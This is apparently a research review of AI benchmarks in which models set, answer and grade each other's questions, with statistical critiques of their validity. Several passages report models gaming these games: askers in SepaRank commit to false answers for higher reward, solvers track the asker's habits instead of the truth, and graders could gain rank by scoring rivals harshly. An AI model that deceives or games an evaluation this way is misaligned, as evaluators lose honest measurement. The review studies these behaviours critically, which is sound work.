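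The agreement on individual claims is better evidence, but many of these claims may have been easy. A claim went to a person whenever the judges disagreed on the exact type of verdict, even if they all agreed that the asker should win because some considered the critique entirely right and others partly right. This probably explains why any two models agreed with each other on at least 54 of the 61 claims. On the exact type of verdict, the models agreed with people only 74% to 82% of the time.

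Judges also read the debate, and they are instructed to treat a concession by the solver as confirming the asker's claim. GPT-3.5 may therefore have needed only to notice that a stronger model had admitted its mistake. A solver that argued only to win would never concede. A harder test of the method would be to tell solvers never to concede and measure how often weak judges still reach the right verdict.

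The model judges settled most disputes without human help, upholding 566 claims about answers and rejecting 10. People could check a random sample of these decisions to find out how often the models agree on a wrong verdict.

### Rewarding askers for disagreement

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes SepaRank, a game intended to work without judges. The asker writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer that the solvers can't see. Each solver then gives a probability that the asker committed to "yes". The asker's answer serves as the reference, whether or not it is true.

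The asker's reward depends on how far apart the solvers' probabilities are, measured by their variance. Each solver's loss depends on how far its probability p is from the committed answer y, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

$$\text{asker's reward} = 4 \times \text{variance}(p_1, \dots, p_m) \qquad \text{solver's loss} = (p - y)^2$$

Suppose five solvers give the probabilities 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.6, so the variance is (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 5 = 0.24, the highest that five solvers can produce. The asker's reward is 0.96. If all five give 0.5, the variance is 0 and so is the reward.

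This makes private information a poor choice for the asker. A solver that considers "yes" and "no" equally likely can answer 0.5 and lose 0.25 for certain. If it answers 0.9, it loses 0.01 when the answer is "yes" and 0.81 when it is "no", for an average of 0.41. A sensible solver therefore answers 0.5, and when all of them do, the asker gets no reward. The same applies to a yes-or-no question about the factors of a huge number, as long as no solver can find them. When an asker asked whether the 1,000th decimal digit of π is odd, GPT-5.4 nano recognised that it couldn't determine the answer and put the probability at about 0.5.

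The argument assumes that solvers answer near 0.5 when they can't determine the answer. If one of the five answers 1 to a question about a hidden number and the others answer 0.5, the asker scores 0.16. If one answers 1, another answers 0 and the other three answer 0.5, the asker scores 0.40. This is a realistic concern because GPT-4o mini was often confident and was on the wrong side 40% of the time. Its average loss was 0.388, which is worse than if it had always answered 0.5.

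The argument also covers only information that no solver has. One asker listed five player names and asked whether the solver's own name was among them. Each solver knows its own name, so if three of the five solvers are on the list and all answer truthfully, the asker earns 0.96 for a question that doesn't test ability. A careful solver would predict the asker's committed answer instead of answering truthfully about itself. In one game, GPT-5.5 worked out from earlier rounds that the asker, called Judy, committed to whatever was true of Judy.

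An asker can also enlarge a small difference between solvers by combining many questions into one. Suppose one solver assigns a 99% probability to each of 50 independent statements and another assigns 95%. If the asker wants to know whether all 50 are true, the first solver should answer 61% and the second 8%, so a difference of 4 percentage points becomes one of 53. Han and colleagues note that such a question may be a legitimate challenge, since getting 50 things right takes more skill than getting one right. They didn't see any models use the strategy.

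The SepaRank experiments used 11 models, each set to the least reasoning it allowed. In one version, the asker wrote a Python program that returns 0 or 1, and in the other it wrote a question in ordinary language. Each version had ten games of 20 rounds, and five solvers answered each question. A model's total score gave equal weight to its results as asker and as solver. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last. The two full rankings had a correlation of 0.93, although the ordinary-language version did not reliably separate the top two models.

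Models can see earlier rounds, so they can copy questions that worked. In the ordinary-language version, the share of duplicate questions rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five. An asker that copies a successful question gets the reward without working out what separates the solvers.

### What false commitments earn

For programs, anyone can check the answer an asker committed to by running the code. The askers committed to the true output 87% of the time. But they earned 2.4 times as much reward, on average, for a false commitment as for a true one, so the 13% of programs with false commitments accounted for about a quarter of their total reward.

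A false commitment can split the panel between solvers that work out the program's output and solvers that expect the asker to lie. GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring model, made false commitments 41% of the time, more than any other model. It sometimes used the same kind of program in different rounds, committing to the true output in one and a false output in another, so solvers couldn't tell from the code which to expect.

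The 2.4 figure may overstate how much an asker gains by lying. An asker can also commit to a false answer because it has misunderstood its own program. This is more likely with tricky programs, which would divide the solvers even if the asker committed to the true answer. Comparing true and false commitments on nearly identical programs, such as those GPT-5.5 reused, would give a better estimate.

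Lying shouldn't earn an asker reward indefinitely. If an asker lies at random half the time, the best response is to answer 0.5 to all its questions, which eliminates the asker's reward. In a version of the game with more reasoning, one asker committed to "no" as the answer to whether 2 + 2 equals 4, and Qwen 3.7-Max answered 0.5 from then on to limit its losses.

But a solver that does this is learning about the asker rather than the subject. Another asker committed to "yes" on whether the current year was 2025, and also on whether it was 2026. Kimi K2.7 noticed that the asker always answered "yes" to such questions and predicted another "yes" with full confidence, which was a good prediction but required no knowledge of the year.

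For questions about programs, an easy remedy is to score solvers against the program's actual output. Solvers would then have no reason to consider whether the asker is lying. For ordinary-language questions, someone would have to establish the true answer, and SepaRank is meant to make that unnecessary.

### Having the models grade one another

*League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has the same eight models write the questions, answer them and grade the answers. The method first appeared in July 2025 as *LLM-Crowdsourced* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which used the same models but three runs per subject instead of five.

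In each run, every model writes one question with a reference answer, and the other seven models answer it. Every model then grades every answer except its own. Five runs of eight questions produce 1,960 grades per subject. In mathematics, graders rank the answers, with 6 points for first place, 5 for second and so on. In programming, they give each answer up to 100 points for correctness, efficiency and readability. A run costs about $1.87 for mathematics and $3.29 for programming.

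Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both subjects and Qwen2.5-Max came last. Guo and colleagues report that the top four in mathematics overlapped by 71% on average and call this highly stable. The figure is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because two random sets of four from eight models would overlap by 50% on average.

To guard against biased grading, no model grades itself, each grader works in a separate conversation, and the final score averages the grades of several models. Hiding the reference answer from the graders left the ranking largely unchanged. At least three people checked every question and reference answer and found none unsolvable or contradictory.

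Models could still favour others from the same company. In programming, the three OpenAI models gave each other's answers 79.9 points on average and other companies' answers 70.9. Guo and colleagues suggest that this could be favouritism, or that OpenAI's answers may have been better. Their table of average grades shows that the five graders from other companies also preferred OpenAI's answers, by about 7 points, so favouritism could explain only about 2 of the 9 points.

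The ban on self-grading also gives strict graders an advantage, which seems a more serious problem. DeepSeek-R1 was the strictest grader in programming, with an average grade of 61, compared with 80 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its low grades pull down every model's score except its own. In the published ranking, DeepSeek-R1 is third with 77.9 points and GPT-4.1 is fourth with 76.6. But if we count only the six models that graded both, GPT-4.1 leads by 79.3 to 76.7. A model could therefore improve its position by grading its rivals harshly. Adjusting for each grader's average strictness would largely fix this, and the ranking system in mathematics mostly avoids it.

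### A reference answer that missed the shortcut

One mathematics question from *League of LLMs* shows how hard it can be to judge answers even with a correct reference answer. Guo and colleagues present it as an example of professional-level question writing by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It defines a sequence that is 1 when the digits of n in base 3 have an even sum and −1 when the sum is odd. The solver has to find the value at s = 0 of the function

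$$F(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{a_n}{n^s}$$

after extending it beyond the region where the sum converges.

The question has a shortcut, although it looks as if it needs a deep result about digits. The place values in base 3 (1, 3, 9 and so on) are all odd, so the sum of the digits is odd exactly when n is odd. The sequence therefore alternates −1, 1, −1, 1, and F is a well-known function whose value at 0 is −1/2.

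Gemini's reference answer doesn't mention this. It gives F(0) as an expression with logarithms and another infinite sum:

$$F(0) = \frac{1}{\ln 3}\left[-\ln 2 + \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} a_m \ln\frac{3m+1}{3m+2}\right]$$

This also equals −1/2, so the reference answer is correct, but a grader has to recognise that it equals a solver's answer of −1/2. The question passed the human check unchanged, which is reasonable if the aim was to find wrong or unsolvable questions. But the check doesn't show whether the graders would recognise a better solution.

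Guo and colleagues use the same question to illustrate what they call memorisation-based answering, a mistake they counted 22 times among 280 answers. DeepSeek-R1 treated the function as if it could be written as an infinite product, which works for similar-looking functions, and got 1. In this case, any grader that worked out the true value could tell that R1 was wrong, even without Gemini's help.

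### What if only the strongest solver is right?

A benchmark for models that surpass their judges should give credit to a solver that is right when everyone else is wrong. The methods differ in how they would treat such a solver:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves unproved | A solver that alone is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | The reference answer is the program's real output | That the skill matters beyond such puzzles | Gets the point |
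| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | A confirmed error is real, if the judge is reliable | That an accepted answer is correct | Has to convince the judges |
| SepaRank | Hidden information earns nothing, if solvers know what they don't know | That the committed answer is true | Gets the largest possible loss if it is certain |
| *League of LLMs* | No model grades its own answer | That graders don't share a mistake | Depends on graders noticing |

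In SepaRank, the best solver could avoid the loss by predicting the other solvers' wrong answer and giving it too. It would then get a good score for a wrong answer even when it could have answered correctly. *League of LLMs* instructs its graders to report when an answer is better than the reference answer, but this doesn't help if they can't identify the better answer.

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking gives the solver the best chance to prove the asker's answer wrong, because a short counterexample can convince a judge who would never have found it. But if a solver does this at the feasibility gate, Marro and colleagues drop the question and the solver gets no point. Giving the solver a point would reward the ability that the benchmark is meant to detect, though it would also encourage solvers to dispute good questions.

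Researchers could test this situation today with questions whose answers they already know. They would choose questions that a strong model answers correctly but several weak models get wrong in the same way. The weak models would then act as asker and judges, and the researchers would count how often the judges mark the strong model's answer as correct.

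## Is writing good questions the same ability as answering them?

GPT-5.4 had the highest solver rating in *MathDuels*, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems. Xu and colleagues conclude that writing problems and solving them are partly separate abilities, and that a benchmark that scores only answers misses the first. This also matters for Ask-E, whose makers argue that an asker needs to understand the solution to separate two solvers. So far, models that answer well also tend to ask well. There are large exceptions, but at least some come from the rules, the prompts or how long a model reasons, rather than from a separate talent for asking.

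### How *MathDuels* rates askers and solvers

*MathDuels* has 19 entrants from nine companies. Four of the models enter twice, once with high and once with low reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks before it answers. Each entrant writes 30 problems, five in each of six areas of mathematics, in three stages:

1. It writes its own instructions for composing a hard problem in the given area.
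2. It follows those instructions and produces a problem with a reference answer, which has to be a single expression.
3. It rewrites the problem, sometimes more than once, to make it harder.

The other 18 entrants try each problem, and a program compares their answers with the reference answer. If any answer differs, the verifier, GPT-5.4, reads the problem, the reference answer, and the solvers' answers and reasoning, then either throws the problem out or picks which answer to treat as correct. It threw out 11 of the 570 problems, leaving 559 problems and 10,062 attempts.

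Xu and colleagues then fit one Rasch model to all the attempts. A solver's rating is its estimated ability. An asker's rating (the "author rating" in the paper) is the average difficulty of its problems. Both use the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and the overall rating is the average of the two. These are some of the results:

| Entrant | Solver rating (rank) | Asker rating (rank) |
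|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 2268 (1) | 1473 (2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2214 (2) | 1624 (1) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1972 (5) | 1123 (13) |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 1958 (6) | 1315 (5) |
| Grok 4.20, high effort | 1950 (7) | 1020 (19) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high effort | 1944 (8) | 1401 (4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 1797 (13) | 1208 (10) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1264 (19) | 1226 (8) |

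Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because solvers got only 62.9% of its problems right, the lowest rate for any asker. Its lead isn't secure, because the confidence intervals for the top two overall ratings (1919 and 1870) overlap, and GPT-5.4 would come first if solving counted for more than about 74% of the total instead of half.

Across all 19 entrants, the ratings for writing and answering questions have a rank correlation of about 0.6. Random error explains little of why the correlation isn't perfect. Judging by the published confidence intervals, removing that error would raise it to about 0.65 at most. Individual entrants matter more. The correlation is 0.65 without the four low-effort entrants, and 0.80 without those four and Grok 4.20. It would be wrong to exclude Grok just because it doesn't fit, but much of the evidence in *MathDuels* for two separate abilities comes from this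 one model.

Harder problems raise an asker's rating more, even when they don't separate the solvers. A problem that all 18 solvers get wrong raises it more than one that half of them get wrong. By contrast, every solver correctly answered the same 39% of the valid problems, even though the askers had tried to make them harder.

### What the hard problems look like

Problems that looked difficult often weren't. GPT-5.2 wrote one in algebraic topology, full of technical terms, with a reported solve rate of 17 out of 19. Only 11 out of 19 solved another of its problems, which was to count the ways to colour the corners of a regular 12-sided polygon red, blue and green, treating rotations and reflections as the same. There must be four corners of each colour and no two neighbours alike, and going round the polygon, each ordered pair of different colours must appear exactly twice.

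Xu and colleagues explain that the topology problem can be solved by a fairly standard method once the solver recognises the theory behind it, while the colouring problem requires the solver to find a way of counting. The strongest askers wrote more problems like the colouring one. Weaker askers mostly wrote textbook exercises, such as checking whether a function is continuous at a point.

### Do newer models write harder problems?

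GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the newest entrants. Of the problems they wrote, 27.6% went unsolved by at least one of the three best earlier solvers (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5), compared with 8.0% of the other askers' problems. Xu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark gets harder as stronger models join.

They give the number of problems by the two newcomers as 275, which can't be right if each wrote 30. The percentages do fit the benchmark as they describe it, because 16 of 58 problems is 27.6% and 40 of the remaining 501 is 8.0%. If those are the real counts, the newcomers' true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 39%, which is still well above 8%. But this is only a reconstruction, and the 275 could also come from a larger run that the paper doesn't describe. (The solve rates out of 19 are odd too, since only 18 entrants could have tried each problem.)

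How well a model writes questions seems to depend on how strong it is rather than how new it is. MiniMax-M2.7 came out in March 2026, a month after Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its asker rating is only 1122.

### Can a competitor check the answers?

GPT-5.4 was both the top solver and the verifier. To see whether this mattered, Xu and colleagues re-verified 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When both verifiers kept a problem, they picked the same answer 99.4% of the time. They disagreed on two answers, and each verifier was wrong once. Taking the majority of three attempts corrected both mistakes.

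The verifiers also agreed 97.5% of the time on whether to keep a problem, but they keep nearly every problem, so they would usually agree by chance. GPT-5.4 dropped 1.9% of all problems, and two verifiers that each dropped 1.9% at random would agree 96% of the time. The verifiers disagreed on about ten problems, nearly as many as GPT-5.4 dropped in the whole benchmark. Ten problems would hardly affect the solver ratings, but they could shift the rating of an asker that has only 30 problems. Gemini also competes in the benchmark, so an outside model would have been a better check.

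The verifier also corrects the reference answer when an asker gets its own problem wrong. One problem Kimi K2.5 wrote was to count the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 that contain no two numbers differing by 1, 2, 10 or 11. This is the same as choosing chairs at a round table with 12 seats so that at least two empty chairs separate any two chosen ones. There is 1 way to choose no chairs, 12 to choose one, 42 to choose two, 40 to choose three and 3 to choose four, for a total of 98. Kimi's reference answer was 199, but nearly all the solvers got 98, and the verifier corrected the reference answer.

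This mistake did little to lower Kimi's rating. When an asker's own answer is wrong, *MathDuels* still credits it with the problem's difficulty, up to the average difficulty of the problems it got right. An asker can therefore earn a good rating with problems it can't solve, though by Ask-E's argument this shouldn't work.

### What if askers have to solve their own puzzles?

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which gives the solver a point if the asker gets its own puzzle wrong. Each puzzle is a short Python function that returns True or False, and the solver has to find an input for which it returns True. The asker submits its own solution with the puzzle and scores a point if that solution works and the solver's doesn't. If both work, the round is a draw.

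The tournament had 18 entrants, including low-effort versions of two models. Each pair played six matches, and each side contributed seven puzzles per match, for a total of 12,852 puzzles.

Askers have to work out their solutions without running the function, which leads to arithmetic mistakes. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for a large solution of u² − 61v² = 1. It used the right method but made a multiplication error, so its value for u is wrong from the sixth digit on.

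Models that were good at solving puzzles also tended to be good at writing them, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But the model that wrote the puzzle won only 16% of rounds. Its opponent solved the puzzle in 56% of rounds, and its own solution was wrong in the other 28%. Henniger and Poesia conclude that creating good puzzles is much harder than solving them.

These figures don't show that, because an asker wins only when a solver fails. Solvers got 77% of the valid puzzles right, so askers could win on at most the other 23%. If every model got better at solving, askers would win less often, even if they wrote the same puzzles.

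The wrong solutions are better evidence that asking is difficult, but they vary enormously between entrants and depend heavily on effort:

| Entrant | Puzzles solved | Own solution wrong | Valid puzzles the opponent failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 97.6% | 9.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 89.3% | 66.4% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | 92.0% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low effort | 85.5% | 17.5% | 14.9% |
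| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.9% | 51.8% | 24.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

At high effort, GPT-5.5 ranked second both as a solver and as an asker. At low effort, it ranked fifth as a solver but twelfth as an asker, because it needed more time to check its puzzles. The low-effort results alone therefore understate how well it can write questions.

In *MathDuels*, by contrast, low effort mostly hurt solving more than asking. Gemini 3 Flash lost 680 points as a solver but only 175 as an asker, and GPT-5.4 lost 310 and 158. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 417 in both roles. The difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from their rules, since a careless mistake in a reference answer loses the asker the round in *The Token Games* but carries little penalty in *MathDuels*.

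### Is an easy puzzle a sign of weakness or of caution?

Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely got its own puzzles wrong, but its opponents solved nearly all of them. It won 13 rounds as an asker and gave away 23 points through wrong solutions, a net loss of 10. Gemini 3 Flash wrote much harder puzzles and won 83 rounds, but gave away 370 points, a net loss of 287. Haiku ranked well above Gemini 3 Flash overall, although it was slightly worse at solving.

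So a model that can't reliably check its own work does better with easy puzzles, and a low win rate may reflect caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be another example. It solved 88.5% of its opponents' puzzles. Of the 714 puzzles it wrote, it got only 17 wrong, but its opponents solved 602. It may have been unable to write harder puzzles, or it may have kept them easy to avoid losing a point. Removing the penalty for a wrong solution would show which, because a model that had been avoiding the penalty could then write harder puzzles without that risk.

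Wrong solutions don't explain the whole gap between the two roles, though. Ranking askers only by how often opponents failed their valid puzzles lowers the correlation with solving from 0.81 to 0.72. Some askers also do seem to write harder puzzles than others. Henniger and Poesia had three models try all the valid puzzles outside the matches, and ranking askers by these models' average failure rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by opponents' failures, with a correlation of 0.99.

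Some of the difficulty comes from trapdoors, like the secret primes in the factoring question. The strongest askers often used codes and ciphers. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography, and nearly half of GPT-5.4's involved hashing, which scrambles data in a way that is hard to undo. The three outside models solved 45% of the cryptography puzzles but 94% of those about manipulating digits. In one of GPT-5.4's puzzles, the solver had to find a factor of a huge number that GPT-5.4 had built from a well-known prime.

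To check for this, Henniger and Poesia had each asker solve its own puzzles again without its notes. GPT-5.4 solved 83% of its valid ones. If askers got points only for puzzles they could solve again, GPT-5.4's share of rounds won would drop from 60% to 46%, Claude Opus 4.8's from 29% to 18% and GPT-5.5's from 38% to 36%. GPT-5.4 would still be first by a wide margin, so trapdoors don't account for its lead.

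### Do good solvers write better tests?

In the two tournaments, a good question is one that opponents get wrong. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, instead measure whether the questions a model writes separate other models. (An earlier project that compares existing benchmarks has the same name.)

Six askers write tests from summaries of the topics and terms in four human-written benchmarks, which cover computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. The askers follow quotas for topic, format and difficulty. The tests come in nine versions, some in Chinese and some involving images. Ten models then answer the questions. Programs grade the answers where possible, and another model grades the rest, about 22%. Automatic checks and a model judge remove questions that are ambiguous, wrongly answered or in the wrong format, leaving 14,893 of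 the original 16,669.

For each question, Zheng and colleagues calculate the correlation between getting it right and doing well on the rest of the test. An asker's discrimination score is the average over its questions. The table shows each asker's score, along with its score on the Chinese computer science test alone:

| Asker | Questions removed | Discrimination, all tests | Discrimination, Chinese computer science |
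|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 0.391 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 0.277 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 0.366 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Qwen3-Next | 14.1% | 0.189 | 0.434 |

Askers that wrote more faulty questions tended to have lower discrimination scores, with a correlation of about −0.62. This makes sense, since faulty questions don't separate models well and some will get past the checks. But there were only six askers, and chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, nearly one time in five. Without GPT-5 mini, which had the fewest faulty questions and the highest discrimination score, the correlation is only −0.15.

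In a human check of 146 questions, at least one of two reviewers found a fatal flaw in five, but they agreed on only one of these, so the check doesn't establish how many were faulty either.

Zheng and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about 0.37 between how well models write tests and how well they answer questions, and describe test design as a distinct ability. This correlation probably also comes from the six askers, because six ranked models can produce a value of 0.37 and eight can't. If so, random rankings would correlate at least this well about a quarter of the time. A true correlation as high as the 0.81 in *The Token Games* could also give this result, so it is almost no evidence about whether the two abilities differ.

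The ranking of the askers also changed a lot from test to test. Qwen3-Next was last overall but first on the Chinese computer science test, where Llama 4 Maverick, second overall, came last. If there is a general ability to write good tests, subject and language can easily affect the ranking more than it does.

The prompts limit the comparison too, because they required the ten models to answer without showing their reasoning, which may understate how well some of them can solve problems. Most of the questions were also easy. On the three tests with published averages for each asker, the models got between 77% and 91% of the questions right, which left little room for askers to show skill at separating strong solvers.

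### Why would a model write a question it knows is wrong?

*Reverse Question Answering* (Balepur, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 models could write a question for a given answer. For the answer 488, GPT-4 asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers, which is 77. GPT-4 correctly answered 77 when given only the question. When Claude Opus wrote a question that didn't match the given answer, it still answered that question correctly 33% of the time, so the models' errors weren't always due to a lack of knowledge.

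When the answer was a whole number, some models, including ones from the Llama 3 and Command R families, were over 80 percentage points less accurate at writing questions than at answering them. A simple question would have been enough, such as 480 + 8 for the answer 488. In a sample of failures from three strong models, many questions combined several steps, while valid questions usually had a single step or asked for a simple fact, such as the number of days in a leap year for 366. Balepur and colleagues suspect that training on people's preferences taught models to favour complicated questions.

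Writing questions is not always harder than answering them. When the answers were names or other facts, the models were slightly more accurate at writing questions than at answering them in 31 of 32 comparisons, presumably because they could ask about whatever they knew best.

For GPT-4, neither examples in the prompt nor step-by-step reasoning helped much with the numbers. But these models date from 2024 or earlier. In *The Token Games*, where the puzzles were far harder, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 at high effort made mistakes in only 5% to 6% of their own solutions. Longer reasoning may have fixed much of the problem, as the results for GPT-5.5 at low effort also suggest.

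### Choosing a question instead of writing one

Writing a good question involves coming up with candidates and recognising which one is good. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps with a version of Twenty Questions. A model sees the problem a machine learning paper addresses and has to find the paper's main idea by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions. A second model answers them from the full text, and three judges score the first model's best guess from 1 to 10. The 200 papers are from a 2026 conference and appeared after the models' training cutoffs.

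In the main experiment on this point, four models each proposed a question in every round, and one of them chose which to ask. These are the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, one of the weaker models, after 30 questions:

| Where the questions came from | Score |
|---|---|
| Its own questions, one at a time | 4.16 |
| Its choice from four of its own proposals | 4.57 |
| A random choice from the four models' proposals | 4.43 |
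| Its choice from the four models' proposals | 5.20 |

The other two weaker models also gained over a point from the shared proposals. GPT-OSS-120B chose GPT-5.4's question 34% of the time and its own 30% of the time, so it wasn't just copying the strongest model. Gao and colleagues conclude that weak models can recognise good questions but often can't come up with them.

However, GPT-5.4 scored about 5.8 alone but only 5.19 when it chose from the four proposals, even though one of them was always its own. It must have passed over some of its better questions, which suggests that choosing is also a weakness, even for the strongest model.

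A weak-to-strong benchmark could use the same division of labour, with several models writing questions and a weak model choosing among them. But a question that helps to find an idea may not separate two solvers, and nobody seems to have tested whether weak models can recognise questions that do. Researchers could test this with the 9,231 valid puzzles from *The Token Games* by showing a model two puzzles, only one of which a given solver had failed, and asking it to guess which. This would measure choosing alone, without penalising arithmetic slips.

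### One ability or two?

If asking is a separate ability, a model that is unusually good at it in one tournament should be unusually good at it in another. Seven models took part in both *MathDuels* and *The Token Games* with high effort or a similar setting. These are the rank correlations between their results:

| | Asking in *The Token Games* | Solving in *The Token Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in *MathDuels* | 0.54 | 0.57 |
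| Solving in *MathDuels* | 0.75 | 0.61 |

A model's rank as an asker in one tournament predicts its rank as an asker in the other no better than its rank as a solver does. Excluding the puzzles with wrong solutions raises the 0.54 to 0.64 but doesn't change this. These results therefore show no sign of a separate ability to write good questions, though one may still exist, because with only seven models, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

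Grok 4.20 is the clearest example. In *MathDuels*, it ranked seventh as a solver and last as an asker, and its results provided much of the evidence that asking and answering are separate abilities. In *The Token Games*, a March version of Grok 4.20 ranked twelfth as a solver and seventh as an asker, which suggests that its last place in *MathDuels* wasn't simply due to a general weakness at asking.

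The mismatch may arise partly because the benchmarks measure different things. *MathDuels* rewards hard problems, *The Token Games* rewards hard puzzles that the asker can solve, and BenchBench rewards questions that separate models. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, an asker's score also depends on how well it finds errors in other models' answers. These skills may have little in common beyond general ability.

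Prompts also have a large effect on how hard the problems are. Xu and colleagues had their four strongest askers write problems in three ways. Solvers failed 5.1% of the time when the askers wrote a problem directly, 9.5% when the askers first wrote their own instructions, and 25.0% when they also rewrote the problem to make it harder. Letting the solvers run code reduced the 25.0% only to 21.1%, so most of the difficulty didn't come from heavy calculation.

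Better prompts wouldn't affect the ranking if they made all four askers' problems harder by the same amount, but Xu and colleagues don't report whether the order changed. Each entrant in *MathDuels* writes its own instructions, so a model that writes poor instructions may produce easy problems even if it could write hard ones. This may have happened to Grok 4.20, whose problems were mostly routine.

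The evidence for a distinct ability is therefore weak. Ask-E's training experiment is also inconclusive, since practice at asking questions improved a small model's answers by only about a point, which may be chance. It still makes sense to report asking and solving separately, as all three benchmarks do. Averaging them, as *MathDuels* does for its overall rating, hides whether a model lost points because it couldn't solve the problems or because it wrote easy ones.

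Researchers could easily test this further by having Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swap the instructions they wrote for themselves in *MathDuels*. If the gap of about 600 points between their asker ratings mostly disappeared, most of it was due to the instructions. If Gemini still wrote much harder problems, that would be better evidence of a difference in ability than any of the correlations so far.

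## Do the scores measure ability outside the game?

The games mostly agree with established benchmarks about which models are strong and which are weak. SepaRank's scores, for example, have a rank correlation of 0.94 with an average of other benchmarks. But almost any test would place GPT-5.5 above GPT-4o mini. The games are meant to rank the best models when ordinary tests no longer can, and there is hardly any evidence yet that they rank those models correctly.

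### What would count as evidence?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the test's makers claim to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as personality directly and have to judge a test by how its results fit with other evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe several kinds of evidence, including these:

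- Content validity: the questions cover all the important parts of the ability.
- Predictive validity: the scores predict later performance.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with other tests of the same ability.
- Discriminant validity: the scores agree less with tests of different abilities.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at major conferences up to 2024. About 53% of the papers gave some evidence for construct validity, 35% compared the benchmark with similar ones, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. SKATE, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking and SepaRank all compared their rankings with other tests, so they did more than most of the reviewed papers.

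Agreement between tests isn't enough to show that they measure ability outside the game, because the tests may all omit the same skills. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a math competition that doesn't allow calculators and therefore uses convenient numbers. A model could do well on AIME and every similar contest but still fail on problems with larger numbers.

### How closely do the rankings match other tests?

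Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, compared their ratings with four published benchmarks. Marro and colleagues used three mathematics competitions, and Han and colleagues compared SepaRank with 13 benchmarks. All three teams had few models, which makes the correlations very uncertain. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r into

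$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and convert both results back.

SepaRank's correlation with GSM-Symbolic, a set of reworked grade-school maths problems, is 0.61. If all 11 models entered the calculation, z is 0.71 and the margin is 0.69, so z could be anywhere from 0.02 to 1.40. That puts the correlation between 0.02 and 0.89. The same calculation for some of the other comparisons gives:

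| Game | Compared with | Models | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKATE | MMLU-Pro | 6 | 0.92 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| SKATE | GPQA Diamond | 5 | 0.90 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| SKATE | Humanity's Last Exam | 5 | 0.58 | −0.62 to 0.97 |
| SKATE | "BigBench Hard" | 5 | 0.30 | −0.79 to 0.93 |
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | AIME 2025 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.37 to 0.97 |
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | HMMT, February 2025 | 8 | 0.82 | 0.27 to 0.97 |
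| SepaRank | Average of benchmarks | 11 | 0.94 | 0.78 to 0.98 |
| SepaRank | AIME | 11 | 0.70 | 0.17 to 0.92 |
| SepaRank | GSM-Symbolic | 11 | 0.61 | 0.02 to 0.89 |

The intervals are approximate because the samples are so small. They also treat the models as independent, although several come from the same company, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

Marro and colleagues publish a much narrower interval for AIME, from 0.74 to 0.95. They resampled the questions but kept the same eight models, so the interval doesn't reflect how much the correlation might change with other models.

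Gould and colleagues were surprised by the low correlation with BigBench Hard. They label the column "BigBench Hard" but cite the paper on BigCodeBench, which tests programming. If the scores come from BigCodeBench, SKATE's scores correlated least with the benchmark closest to its own task. This result may not be meaningful, because a random ranking of five models would match at least this well about a third of the time.

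SepaRank's 0.94 is a correlation with an average, which can hide disagreements. *YourBench* (2025), which presents a tool that writes tests from documents, compares the tool's questions with the originals in seven subjects of MMLU, an older exam-style benchmark. The two sets of questions ranked eight models identically by average score across the subjects. But the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.38 across the 56 combinations of model and subject. Part of that drop could come from new questions that were easier than the originals in some subjects and harder in others. Still, a test that matches the overall ranking perfectly can be a poor guide to any one subject.

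### Why do mixed pools produce high correlations?

A pool that runs from very weak to very strong models will produce a high correlation even if neither test can put the leaders in order. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, each with random errors of the same size. The correlation between their scores is then

$$r = \frac{\text{variance of ability}}{\text{variance of ability} + \text{variance of error}}$$

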